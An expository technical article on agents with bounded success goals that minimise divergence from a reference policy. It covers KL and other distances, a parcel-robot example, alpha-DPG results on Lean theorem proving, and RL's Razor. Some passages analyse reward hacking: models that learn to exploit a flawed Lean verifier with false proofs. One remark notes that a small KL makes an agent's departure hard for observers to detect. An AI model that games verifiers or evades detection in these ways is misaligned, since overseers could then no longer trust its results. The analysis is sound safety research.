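# Distance from a default or reference policy as the secondary cost of an agent with a bounded goal

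## Reaching a goal with a set probability, then staying close to a reference

A bounded goal requires an agent only to succeed with some stated probability. For example, a robot may have to deliver a parcel nine times out of ten, rather than make delivery as likely as possible. There are usually many ways to meet a bounded goal, and the agent chooses among them using a secondary cost. One family of secondary costs measures how far the agent departs from a reference, which may be an existing AI model, a human demonstrator, the controller that already runs a machine, or inaction.

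Interest in such agents arose because an agent that maximizes a flawed score can reach a high score in ways its designers never intended, often through extreme actions. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that giving up maximization leaves room to prefer more conservative behaviour. Staying close to a reference is one way to use that room, but it is not automatically safe, because an agent that stays close to a careless reference will be careless too.

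### What a threshold leaves open

A policy is a rule that assigns, in every situation, a probability to each available action. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state through a limited number of steps. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes the probability of a whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in an episode, as a product over the steps:

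P(trajectory) = P(first state) × ∏ π(action | state) × P(next state | state, action)

The agent controls only the factor π. Some trajectories count as successes, and P(success) under π is the sum of their probabilities. The designer sets a success threshold p, and the policy meets the goal if P(success) is at least p. The base success rate s is the success probability of the reference policy π0.

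Many different policies can meet the same probability threshold, because the threshold constrains only one number and a policy consists of many. Dima and colleagues give the example of an agent that must buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mixture, for at most one euro apiece. If prices allow, the agent can buy any mixture or choose among the mixtures at random. Their planner's goal is a range of acceptable expected totals, and a requirement that some event have probability at least α becomes the range from α to 1. An agent can reach any probability between the lowest and highest achievable by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between the policies that give those two extremes. A maximizer has a choice only when several policies tie for best.

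### The formal problem and its two relatives

Let D(π, π0) be some measure of how far the agent's policy π is from the reference policy π0. The agent with a bounded goal solves the threshold form of the problem below. The other two forms use the same quantities.

- Threshold form: minimize D(π, π0) subject to P(success) ≥ p.
- Budget form: maximize P(success) subject to D(π, π0) ≤ Δ.
- Weighted form: maximize P(success) − β D(π, π0), where β is the penalty weight.

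Several fields have arrived at these problems separately. The survey *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (Garrabé and Russo, 2022) is built around a general problem in which a decision-maker minimizes an expected cost while keeping the state inside a chosen set with probability at least 1 − ε at every step. This becomes the threshold form if the cost is the distance from a reference and the constraint applies only at the end of the episode. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes all three forms for controllers that should issue few commands: using the fewest commands that satisfy the requirements, getting the best performance under a cap on commands, and optimizing a mixture of performance and command count.

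Work on language models mostly uses the budget and weighted forms, with a general reward in place of the probability of success. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives both, but multiplies the penalty by 1/β, so a large β there means a weak pull towards the reference. An exception is *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), in which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman look for the model closest to the original among all models that give certain features of the text a set frequency. For example, they might require every text to be about sports and half of the texts to have a female character. This is nearly the threshold form, but they require the frequency to equal the target, so a model that already had a female character in 60 percent of its texts would have to come down to 50.

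### Four ways to measure the distance

A pump with two actions, staying idle or running, illustrates the definitions. Running it takes four commands. The reference policy runs the pump with probability 0.2, and the agent runs it with probability 0.5.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same event. With a finite set of actions, it equals half the sum of |π(a) − π0(a)| over all actions, which is 0.3 here.

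The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the expected log ratio of the agent's probabilities to the reference's, with actions drawn from the agent:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / π0(a)]

For the pump this gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The chi-squared divergence, Σ (π(a) − π0(a))² / π0(a), squares each difference in probability, divides the square by the reference's probability, and sums the results. For the pump, it is 0.09/0.8 + 0.09/0.2 = 0.5625.

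Action distance from a no-op (the action of doing nothing) uses inaction as its reference and counts the commands the agent issues. An agent that runs the pump half the time issues two commands on average. KL cannot replace this count, because a reference that never acts gives every command probability zero, which puts any agent that acts at all infinitely far away. The count is the number of non-zero entries in the list of commands. Ballotta and colleagues point out that minimizing it exactly is a combinatorial problem and usually intractable, so engineers minimize the sum of the commands' absolute sizes instead or use a greedy search. In continuous time, *Maximum Hands-Off Control* (2014) replaces the count with the total length of the intervals in which the command is not zero. The paper is aimed at behaviour such as an engine shutting down instead of idling.

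The four distances disagree most over rare actions:

| Reference runs the pump with | Agent runs it with | Total variation | KL(π‖π0), nats | Chi-squared | Expected commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.223 | 0.5625 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.0625 | 1.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.06 | about 10,000 | 0.4 |

In each of the last two rows, the agent raises the probability of running by 0.1, so total variation is the same, even though in one row the agent does slightly more of something ordinary and in the other it does something the reference almost never does. Between the rows, KL rises nearly fortyfold and chi-squared rises by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. The command count falls because it doesn't depend on what the reference used to do.

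Total variation has a worse defect as a secondary cost. To raise its probability of success from s to p, an agent must move at least p − s of probability from failing actions to successful ones. If it moves only that much, the total variation is p − s however the agent divides that probability among the successful actions. The secondary cost was meant to favor common ways of succeeding over bizarre ones, and total variation does not do this. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for the budget form. They show that under a cap on total variation, only actions that are optimal for the agent's utility function gain probability, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. They prefer KL because an outcome that is impossible under the reference stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL from it.

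The order of the two arguments matters. If the reference always leaves the pump idle and the agent runs it half the time, KL(π‖π0) is infinite while KL(π0‖π) is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Papers differ on which order they call "forward" and which "reverse", so writing out both arguments is clearer. Khalifa and colleagues, in describing their optimization problem, call the divergence with the new model first "forward", while *Don't Forget Your Teacher* (2019), where a student policy must stay near a teacher's, calls the divergence with the student first "reverse".

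Over a longer episode, the KL between the two distributions of trajectories is the expected sum of the log ratios at each step. The environment's probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, provided that the agent cannot change them. Some formulations neglect this condition. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, trace the use of KL from nominal dynamics as a control cost to work by Todorov in 2007. They warn that if the nominal dynamics include something like the wind acting on a vehicle, the standard solution alters the probabilities of the wind as well as those of the steering. Levine finds the same fault in a method that infers a policy by assuming that the episode went well. The resulting agent takes extreme risks, as if it could count on good luck.

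If the reference policy π0 picks uniformly among the actions, KL(π‖π0) equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the entropy of π, which measures how random π is. The weighted form then rewards the agent for both success and randomness, an objective Levine calls maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

### KL as evidence

KL also measures how quickly an observer can expect to tell from the actions whether the agent or the reference policy is in control. Each action shifts the observer's log odds by ln [π(a)/π0(a)]. A running pump shifts them by 0.92 nats towards the agent, and an idle pump shifts them by 0.47 nats towards the reference. If the agent is in control, the average shift is 0.223 nats per episode, which is KL(π‖π0). After thirteen or fourteen independent episodes, the expected total reaches ln 20, enough to turn even odds into twenty to one. Cohen and colleagues interpret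 their own KL constraint this way, taking the worst case over everything the agent might observe.

A small KL therefore also makes a departure from the reference hard to notice.

### When the three forms agree

The three forms have a long history in the mathematics of inverse problems, which involve reconstructing something, such as an image, from noisy data. There, success means fitting the data well, and distance measures departure from prior expectations. Lorenz and Worliczek (2012), in *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes*, prove three implications, stated here in terms of the agent's problem. A unique solution of the budget form also solves the threshold form, with p set to that solution's probability of success. A unique solution of the threshold form also solves the budget form, with Δ set to that solution's distance from the reference. A unique solution of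 the weighted form solves both of the others.

The constrained form cannot always be converted back to the weighted form. In Lorenz and Worliczek's counterexample, the unknown is a single number x, the prior expectation is −1 and the data are fitted best by x = 1. The misfit, 1 − 4x³ + 3x⁴, falls all the way to x = 1 but is momentarily flat at x = 0. If x may lie at most 1 away from the prior, the best choice is 0. No penalty weight will produce this choice, because a small step from 0 back towards the prior reduces the penalty and barely worsens the fit.

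Convexity rules such cases out, except at the extremes of the range. Under KL, the required convexity holds for an agent that can use any randomized policy, because P(success) is linear in the trajectory probabilities and KL is convex in them. Suppose that running the pump always fills the tank and that a full tank counts as success. Then a threshold of 0.5, a budget of 0.223 nats and a penalty weight of 0.72 all select the policy that runs the pump half the time. The penalty weight β "determines a point on the reward-KL trade-off" (*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, 2026). Certain success is one of the exceptions, because if the reference sometimes fails, no positive β reaches it under KL.

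A command count behaves differently because it is linear, and linear costs produce ties. With four commands per run, the weighted agent always runs the pump if β is below 0.25 and never runs it if β is above 0.25. At exactly 0.25, every mixture of the two is equally good. A threshold of 0.5 selects running the pump half the time, but no penalty weight selects only that policy. *Regularization of ill-posed problems with non-negative solutions* (2018), whose setting includes KL, also makes the equivalence of the three forms conditional on unique solutions. It adds that even then, the ways people choose the settings in practice may lead to different answers.

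That last point matters most for agents, because a designer fixes p, Δ or β in advance, often without knowing s. The table below shows the probability of success under KL as the reference gets worse or better, with the three settings fixed at the values that agree for the pump at s = 0.20.

| Agent | s = 0.05 | s = 0.20 | s = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Budget, 0.223 nats | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
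| Weighted, β = 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The best of the three references already meets the goal, so the threshold agent copies it at a distance of zero. *Lagrange duality for the Morozov principle* (2014) identifies this situation, a constraint that is met with room to spare, as the only one in which its threshold and weighted problems have different solutions. The budget agent raises its probability of success to 0.90, because it uses its whole budget even when the goal doesn't require it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the best policy within a KL budget is unique and that its KL equals the budget exactly. If the reward records only success or failure, this holds until the budget is large enough to make success certain, after which more KL has no benefit. The agents that Cohen and colleagues trained with a budget of 10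 nats per episode used almost all of it.

With the worst reference, which has a base success rate of 0.05, the agent must go 0.83 nats from the reference to reach 0.5. That is nearly four times the budget agent's limit, and the threshold form doesn't prevent it. If the reference never succeeds, no policy at a finite KL meets the threshold. The threshold form limits the success probability the agent aims for but not how far it departs from the reference, while the budget form does the reverse. Lorenz and Worliczek advise choosing between the forms by what one knows beforehand, and their advice applies here too. A designer can set p if they know how often the job has to succeed, or Δ if they know how much departure is tolerable, but it is hard to think of a designer who would know β.

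### The parcel robot

We can compare the secondary costs with a small example. A robot must deliver a parcel with success threshold p = 0.9. In each episode it chooses once whether to wait, take the path, or cross a flower bed. Both routes always succeed, so the base success rate is the sum of their base probabilities, s = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

| Action | Probability under the reference policy | Parcel delivered | Commands |
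|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.90 | no | 0 |
| Take the path | 0.09 | yes | 10 |
| Cross the flower bed | 0.01 | yes | 6 |

Any policy that waits at most one time in ten meets the threshold, however it divides its deliveries between the path and the flower bed, because flowers are not part of the definition of success. The only sign of the flowers in the table is that the reference policy takes the path nine times as often as it crosses the bed, although crossing saves four commands.

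## A language model restricted to correct answers

A mathematics problem can have many correct solutions, and a language model that attempts it repeatedly will usually produce both correct and incorrect ones. Developers often improve such a model by rewarding the answers that a checking program accepts. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) starts by defining the model that this training should produce. That model answers every problem correctly and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL, to the base model, which is the language model before this training. This is the threshold form with p = 1 and the base model as the reference policy. The problem has an exact solution, which extends to lower thresholds.

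### Deleting the wrong answers

For a given problem, the base model assigns each answer y a probability π0(y). A checking program, the verifier, labels every answer correct or incorrect, and the base success rate s is the total probability of the correct ones. Kruszewski and colleagues obtain their target t by deleting the incorrect answers and dividing the remaining probabilities by s, so that they again add up to one:

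t(y) = π0(y) / s if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

The smallest example has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and the verifier rejects only the second. The two correct answers have a total probability s of 0.66, and the target gives each of them 0.5.

To see why no other policy that is always correct lies closer to the base model, take any such policy π. Every answer it gives is correct, so π0(y) = s t(y), and the log ratio splits into two parts:

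ln [π(y) / π0(y)] = ln [π(y) / t(y)] + ln (1/s)

Averaging over the answers that π gives,

KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖t) + ln (1/s)

The term ln (1/s) is the same for every always-correct policy. KL(π‖t) is never negative and is zero only when π equals t, so the target is the unique solution. Its distance from the base model is ln (1/s), which is 0.42 nats in the three-answer example and 6.9 nats for a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts.

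### Thresholds below certainty

Suppose now that the agent must succeed only with probability p, where p is greater than s. We can describe any policy in two stages: whether it succeeds, which happens with some probability q, and then which successful or failing behaviour it shows. The KL from the reference splits in the same way:

KL(π‖π0) = q ln (q/s) + (1 − q) ln ((1 − q)/(1 − s)) + q KL(successes) + (1 − q) KL(failures)

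KL(successes) compares the two policies' behaviour in successful episodes only, and KL(failures) does the same for failed ones. Both are zero if the agent succeeds and fails in the same ways as the reference. The remainder depends only on q and grows as q rises above s, so the agent does best by setting q to exactly p.

The closest policy that meets the threshold is therefore a mixture. With probability p it samples the reference's behaviour given success, and with probability 1 − p it samples the reference's behaviour given failure. Its cost is

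p ln (p/s) + (1 − p) ln ((1 − p)/(1 − s))

Each successful behaviour becomes p/s times as likely as under the reference, and each failing behaviour (1 − p)/(1 − s) times as likely. Setting p = 1 gives the filter of Kruszewski and colleagues.

An agent that can check its work before committing to it can follow this policy without any training. It draws attempts from the reference until one succeeds or it has made k attempts, and submits the last one. If the reference succeeds with probability s, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. Its successes have the same distribution as the reference's successes, and its failures the same distribution as the reference's failures. If s is 0.1, 22 attempts are enough to reach a threshold of 0.9. The method suits proofs, because a failed draft does no harm, but it doesn't suit a robot that might cross a flower bed, because the robot can't undo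 the damage.

The weighted form leads to the same family of policies. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show that for a reward r(y), the exact optimum multiplies each π0(y) by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) and leaves the ratios between the probabilities of successes unchanged. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the optimum approaches their filter as β goes to zero. With s = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy already fails only about four times in ten thousand.

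When a language model faces many problems, it also matters whether the threshold p applies to the success rate on each problem or to the average across problems. If only the average must reach p, the policy closest to the base model multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor. Suppose the base model solves one problem half the time and another one time in a hundred, and the average must reach 0.75. The agent then solves the easy problem 99 percent of the time and the hard one 51 percent of the time, so nearly all of its failures are on the hard problem.

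### What the mixture takes for granted

Philosophers know the mixture as Jeffrey's rule, a way of revising beliefs when new evidence makes an event more probable without making it certain. The rule gives the event its new probability and leaves all probabilities conditional on the event, or on its absence, unchanged. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, describe minimizing KL from the old beliefs as a generalization of this rule. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) warns that such a revision needs a judgement that the old conditional probabilities are still relevant, which minimizing KL does not supply.

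For an agent, this means someone has to judge whether the reference's way of succeeding is still sensible when the agent must succeed much more often. Suppose the parcel robot's reference waits mainly when the path is icy. If the agent's policy doesn't take the ice into account, the agent will copy the reference's good-weather preference for the path and apply it even when the weather is bad.

The rule also has odd effects when a goal concerns a rate within some group of cases. Grünwald and Halpern discuss van Fraassen's puzzle about Judy Benjamin, who is lost and considers four areas equally likely, two in red territory and two in blue. She then learns that if she is in red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in a particular one of its two areas. Minimizing KL raises her probability of being in blue territory, although she has learned nothing about which territory she is in.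 Similarly, suppose an agent's reference policy attempts half of its jobs and succeeds at half of those. If a designer requires success in three quarters of the jobs attempted, the closest policy meets the requirement partly by attempting fewer jobs, about 47 percent of them. A threshold on success across all jobs doesn't have this effect.

### The parcel robot under KL

For the parcel robot, p/s is nine, so each way of delivering becomes nine times as likely and waiting becomes one ninth as likely. The table compares this solution with two other policies that deliver equally often.

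| Policy | Wait | Take the path | Cross the flower bed | KL(π‖π0), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Closest policy | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.76 |
| Deliver by the path only | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Deliver across the bed only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 3.83 |

Minimizing KL keeps the robot from using the flower bed as its main route, because that would require more than twice the minimum KL. But the robot still crosses the bed in 9 percent of episodes, compared with 1 percent under the reference policy. Every way of succeeding becomes p/s times as likely, including rare harmful ones.

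Sparing the flowers altogether would move the agent only another 0.09 nats from the reference. In general, avoiding a harmful method that accounts for a share h of the reference's successes moves the agent an extra p ln (1/(1 − h)) nats away, which is roughly p times h when h is small. The agent won't move even this small extra distance unless the designer forbids the harm, and the designer can forbid only harms they have thought of.

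The factor p/s is largest on tasks at which the reference rarely succeeds. Suppose the reference is a base model that solves a hard problem honestly once in ten thousand attempts and tricks the verifier once in a thousand. Ten out of eleven answers the verifier accepts are then tricks, so a model restricted to accepted answers will cheat about 91 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for the base model.

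Verifiers do have such flaws. Kruszewski and colleagues check answers with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Lean versions before 4.20.0 could accept certain incomplete proofs, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three among the results claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a trained theorem prover. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) attributes another false proof to the same flaw in version 4.9.0, the version Kruszewski and colleagues used. A filter built on that version keeps any such proofs the base model writes and makes them 1/s times as likely.

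If a designer sets p at 0.9, the robot will spend the remaining tenth of its episodes waiting only if that is how the reference fails. If the reference instead waits with probability 0.81 and rolls onto the road with probability 0.09, the closest policy waits with probability 0.09 and rolls onto the road with probability 0.01. It enters the road less often than the reference did, but one failure in ten is still dangerous. Failing only by waiting would add 0.01 nats to its distance from the reference, and again the agent won't make that change unprompted.

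Raising the threshold p from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces road incidents from 1 percent of episodes to 0.1 percent, but increases flower-bed crossings from 9 percent to 9.9 percent. A high threshold therefore makes sense if the main danger comes from the reference's failures, and a low one if it comes from its successes.

### Text with a stated share of some property

Khalifa and colleagues had already solved this kind of problem for properties of text. If every text must have a property, their solution is the same filter that Kruszewski and colleagues applied to correct answers. If a property must have some other frequency, their solution multiplies the base model's probability for each text by the exponential of a weighted sum of the text's properties, with weights chosen to produce the required frequencies. With one yes-or-no property, this solution reduces to the mixture derived above.

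In their main example, Khalifa and colleagues started with a model that wrote only 7.4 percent of its biographies about women and asked for 50 percent. The exact solution makes each biography of a woman 6.8 times as likely and each of the others about half as likely, which puts the new model 0.65 nats from the base model. It doesn't change what the women's biographies say, so if the base model gives women a narrow range of careers, the new model will too. Changing the careers requires further constraints. In a separate test with four constraints, they asked for 40 percent of biographies to be about science, 40 percent about art, and 10 percent each about business and sports.

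| Share of biographies | Base model | Required | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| About women | 7.4% | 50% | about 36% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | about 20% |
| Art | about 10% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The trained models changed in the right direction but fell well short where the required change was large. The exact solution would have met every requirement, so the shortfall comes from training a network to imitate it.

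Korbak and colleagues point out that a reward for individual texts cannot express a demand that half of all texts mention women, because that demand concerns the whole collection. Adding a KL penalty makes this possible, because the optimum of the weighted form is the same mixture. For the biographies, a reward of 1 for each text about a woman and a penalty weight β of 0.40 would in theory produce exactly half. But the designer could find that weight only by first measuring the 7.4 percent. Korbak and colleagues describe β as a setting "without a clear meaning".

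### Why training misses the target

Khalifa and colleagues also compared their method with more familiar kinds of training in 17 experiments. In each, every text had to meet one requirement, such as containing a certain word or having a certain tone. In one experiment, a classifier had to rate the text as very positive. Training only on a reward for meeting this requirement produced garbled praise, such as "performance performance performance". Training on the reward minus a KL penalty, which is the weighted form, gave fluent text but little variety. Among 10,000 samples from this model, one sentence appeared 4,418 times and another 3,560 times.

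The loss of variety must have arisen in training, because the exact optimum of the weighted form cannot explain those repetitions. The optimum preserves the ratios among acceptable texts, so a sentence could make up 44 percent of those texts only if it already made up 44 percent of the base model's very positive texts.

Kruszewski and colleagues offer an explanation based on how training measures distance from its target. A network generates its answers piece by piece and uses the same weights for every problem, so training rarely reaches the target exactly, and the distance measure determines which errors remain. Rewarding correct answers with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing KL(π‖tβ), where tβ is the optimum of the weighted form. When β is small, almost all of this quantity comes from incorrect answers, so a model that produces only one correct answer to each problem does nearly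 as well as one that produces them all.

With the arguments reversed, the divergence KL(t‖π) is large when the model gives some correct answers much less probability than the target does, and infinite if it gives any of the target's answers zero probability. Incorrect answers raise it only moderately. Minimizing it therefore preserves variety but allows more mistakes.

Between the two lies a family of distances called α-divergences:

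Dα(π, t) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α t(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

As α approaches 0 this becomes KL(t‖π), and as α approaches 1 it becomes KL(π‖t). Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate the range with three candidate models for their three-answer problem, where the target is 0.5, 0, 0.5:

| Candidate's probabilities | Correct | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 66% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.1 |
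| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 90% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.3 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 90% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.6 |

With α near 0, the base model ranks best, even though it is wrong a third of the time. With α at 0.99, it ranks far behind the others, and the two models that are right 90 percent of the time are nearly tied, although one of them has almost stopped giving one of the correct answers. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence always splits into a penalty for probability on incorrect answers and a term for the mismatch among correct ones. As α approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, while the mismatch term stays finite.

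The training method, α-DPG, scores each answer y that the model generates as (t(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, with a maximum of 10, where t(y) is the answer's probability under the target and π(y) is its probability under the current model. An incorrect answer scores −1 for any α. If the target gives a correct answer probability 0.5 and the current model gives it only 0.1, the answer scores 4 with α = 0, so training strongly encourages it. With α = 0.999 it scores 0.002, almost the same as any other correct answer, and the method becomes ordinary training on a reward for correctness.

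Computing t(y) requires the base success rate on each problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate this rate during training from four answers, correct for the current model having written them, and set a minimum of one in ten thousand. A more careful estimate, from 128 answers by the base model, brought no clear improvement.

Incomplete training also weakens the limit on harm, because the factor p/s applies only to the exact solution. If training concentrates on a few ways of succeeding, a harmful one may be among them, and the parcel robot could end up crossing the flower bed in most episodes. The theorem provers may be an example. The smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 beat a version almost a hundred times its size on certain problems, and *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model had learned to exploit the flaw in Lean while the larger one had not. This explanation is a conjecture,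 but it is consistent with chance helping to decide which successful method takes over.

### The theorem-proving experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. They took about 10,000 solvable problems, held back 200 for testing, and trained each version for 200 steps of 512 proofs. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise.

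They measured precision by pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and coverage by pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@256 is also the success rate of the retry method described earlier, with k = 256.

Kruszewski and colleagues mainly compared their method with GRPO, a common method that generates several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They ran GRPO both without a KL penalty and with a fairly strong one. They also tried methods designed to preserve variety, including one that gives extra credit for unlikely proofs and pass@k training, which rewards success within a group of attempts. The last column of the table shows the variety of earlier theorems that the proofs use, measured as entropy in nats.

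| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| Extra credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

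Training with GRPO without a penalty made the model much more reliable on single attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, however, it solved 11 fewer problems than the base model, which had already caught up by 16 attempts. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, the GRPO model produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

Changing α moved the trained model along the same trade-off. At 0.999, the model behaved like one trained with GRPO, making many medium-difficulty problems easy but losing others altogether. At 0.25, it made fewer problems easy but lost only three, and it had the best coverage of any model tested. The margin is small, however. It covered 177 of 200 problems (88.5 percent), four more than the base model and two more than pass@k training. The evidence that GRPO reduces coverage is stronger, because other methods that rewarded only correctness also reduced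 it. All the results come from one base model and one task, limits that Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge. They also found α-DPG unstable at low α unless they capped the score.

No model came near the target, which would solve on its first attempt every problem that the base model can solve at all. At a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the exact optimum of the objective as Kruszewski and colleagues write it would almost never fail on a problem that the base model solves even one time in ten. The model trained with GRPO at that weight failed on 39 percent of its attempts. A designer who derives p from β will therefore badly overestimate how often the trained agent succeeds, and should measure its success rate instead.

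A low α preserves variety but also leaves more incorrect answers in place. Kruszewski and colleagues consider this harmless in theorem proving, where Lean rejects the incorrect proofs, but potentially more worrying when the requirement concerns a model's behavior.

### Is the target itself too narrow?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute the explanation based on the direction of KL. They argue that a sufficiently flexible model can reach its target with either direction, and that the target often lacks variety. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the base model, whatever the penalty weight, so an answer that was a thousand times rarer than the other remains so.

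The disagreement is partly about what variety means. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be likely, while Kruszewski and colleagues want every correct answer the base model could give to remain possible. The filter achieves only the second, more modest aim. But it cannot explain why GRPO stopped solving some problems, because it makes every correct answer more likely and so can only raise pass@256. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The Lean results are consistent with this view, since adding the penalty to GRPO restored its coverage but removed much of its gain in precision.

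Both of these papers propose ways to even out the probabilities of successful answers. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold become equally likely at the optimum, and report better quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability. These changes make sense for a search where every accepted answer is welcome. For an agent that stays near a reference because its definition of success is incomplete, they would remove the protection the reference provides. A parcel robot that made all successful deliveries equally likely would cross the flower bed in 45 percent of episodes, because the reference's preference for the path was the only thing that counted against crossing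 it.

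## Reinforcement learning rewarded only for success

Kruszewski and colleagues calculated a target from the base model and trained towards it. In most reinforcement learning, the agent just tries something, finds out whether it succeeded, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The reward doesn't depend on the starting policy, so the agent could in principle end up far from it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that, among the many policies that do a new task well, this kind of training tends to lead to those with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model. If so, the designer gets a secondary cost without having to specify one. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning usually disturbs a model less than training it to imitate someone else's answers, but weaker evidence that KL explains why.

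### Filtering and fitting

Shenfeld and colleagues analyse policy gradient methods, which raise the log probability of each sampled action in proportion to its reward. If success earns 1 and failure 0, only the successes count. The average update then points in the same direction as supervised training on the policy's own successes, so training resembles a repetition of two steps:

1. Filter out the current policy's failures, which leaves the closest always-successful distribution.
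2. Fit the agent's policy to the filtered distribution.

According to the theorem in *RL's Razor*, this process converges to the policy that minimizes KL(π‖π0) among the always-successful policies the agent can represent. The theorem covers a single choice from a finite set of outputs, with a reward of 0 or 1 and exact fitting. The policies must also form an exponential family, meaning that their log probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features plus a normalizing constant. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this condition, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, so for them the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it. The conditions also require every policy to give every output some probability, and at least one policy to never fail. These two requirements conflict if any output is a failure, so the theorem makes sense only as a statement about a limit.

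Exact fitting matters because the filter preserves the ratios among successes, so later rounds never correct an early error in those ratios. Shenfeld and colleagues extend the result to inexact fits whose errors have a finite sum, but that condition seems too weak.

The parcel robot shows how ordinary training makes such errors. Suppose each of its three actions has one adjustable score, and the robot is trained by very small policy gradient steps with no sampling noise. Each successful action's score rises in proportion to the action's current probability, so the score of the more common one rises faster. By the time the robot delivers nine times in ten, it takes the path in 88.8 percent of episodes and crosses the flower bed in 1.2 percent. The closest policy that delivers as often would cross the bed in 9 percent.

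With further training, the robot approaches a policy of always taking the path. That policy is 2.41 nats from the reference, while the closest policy that always succeeds is 2.30 nats away. Always taking the path spares the flowers, but if the reference had crossed the bed more often than it took the path, the robot would have ended up crossing every time. The extra distance is small because the path accounts for nine tenths of the reference's successes. For a language model whose most common correct answer makes up a thousandth of its correct answers, settling on that answer would add 6.9 nats.

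A reward given only for success also sets no target success rate. Training keeps raising the probability of success, so a designer who needs only nine deliveries in ten to succeed has to stop training when the agent reaches that rate.

### Learning a new task without losing the old ones

Networks trained on a new task often get worse at earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much forgetting resulted from reinforcement learning that rewarded only success, with no KL penalty, and from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

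They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The supervised runs in mathematics and chemistry used correct answers written by two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting with tests of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, to pick up a can in simulation, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

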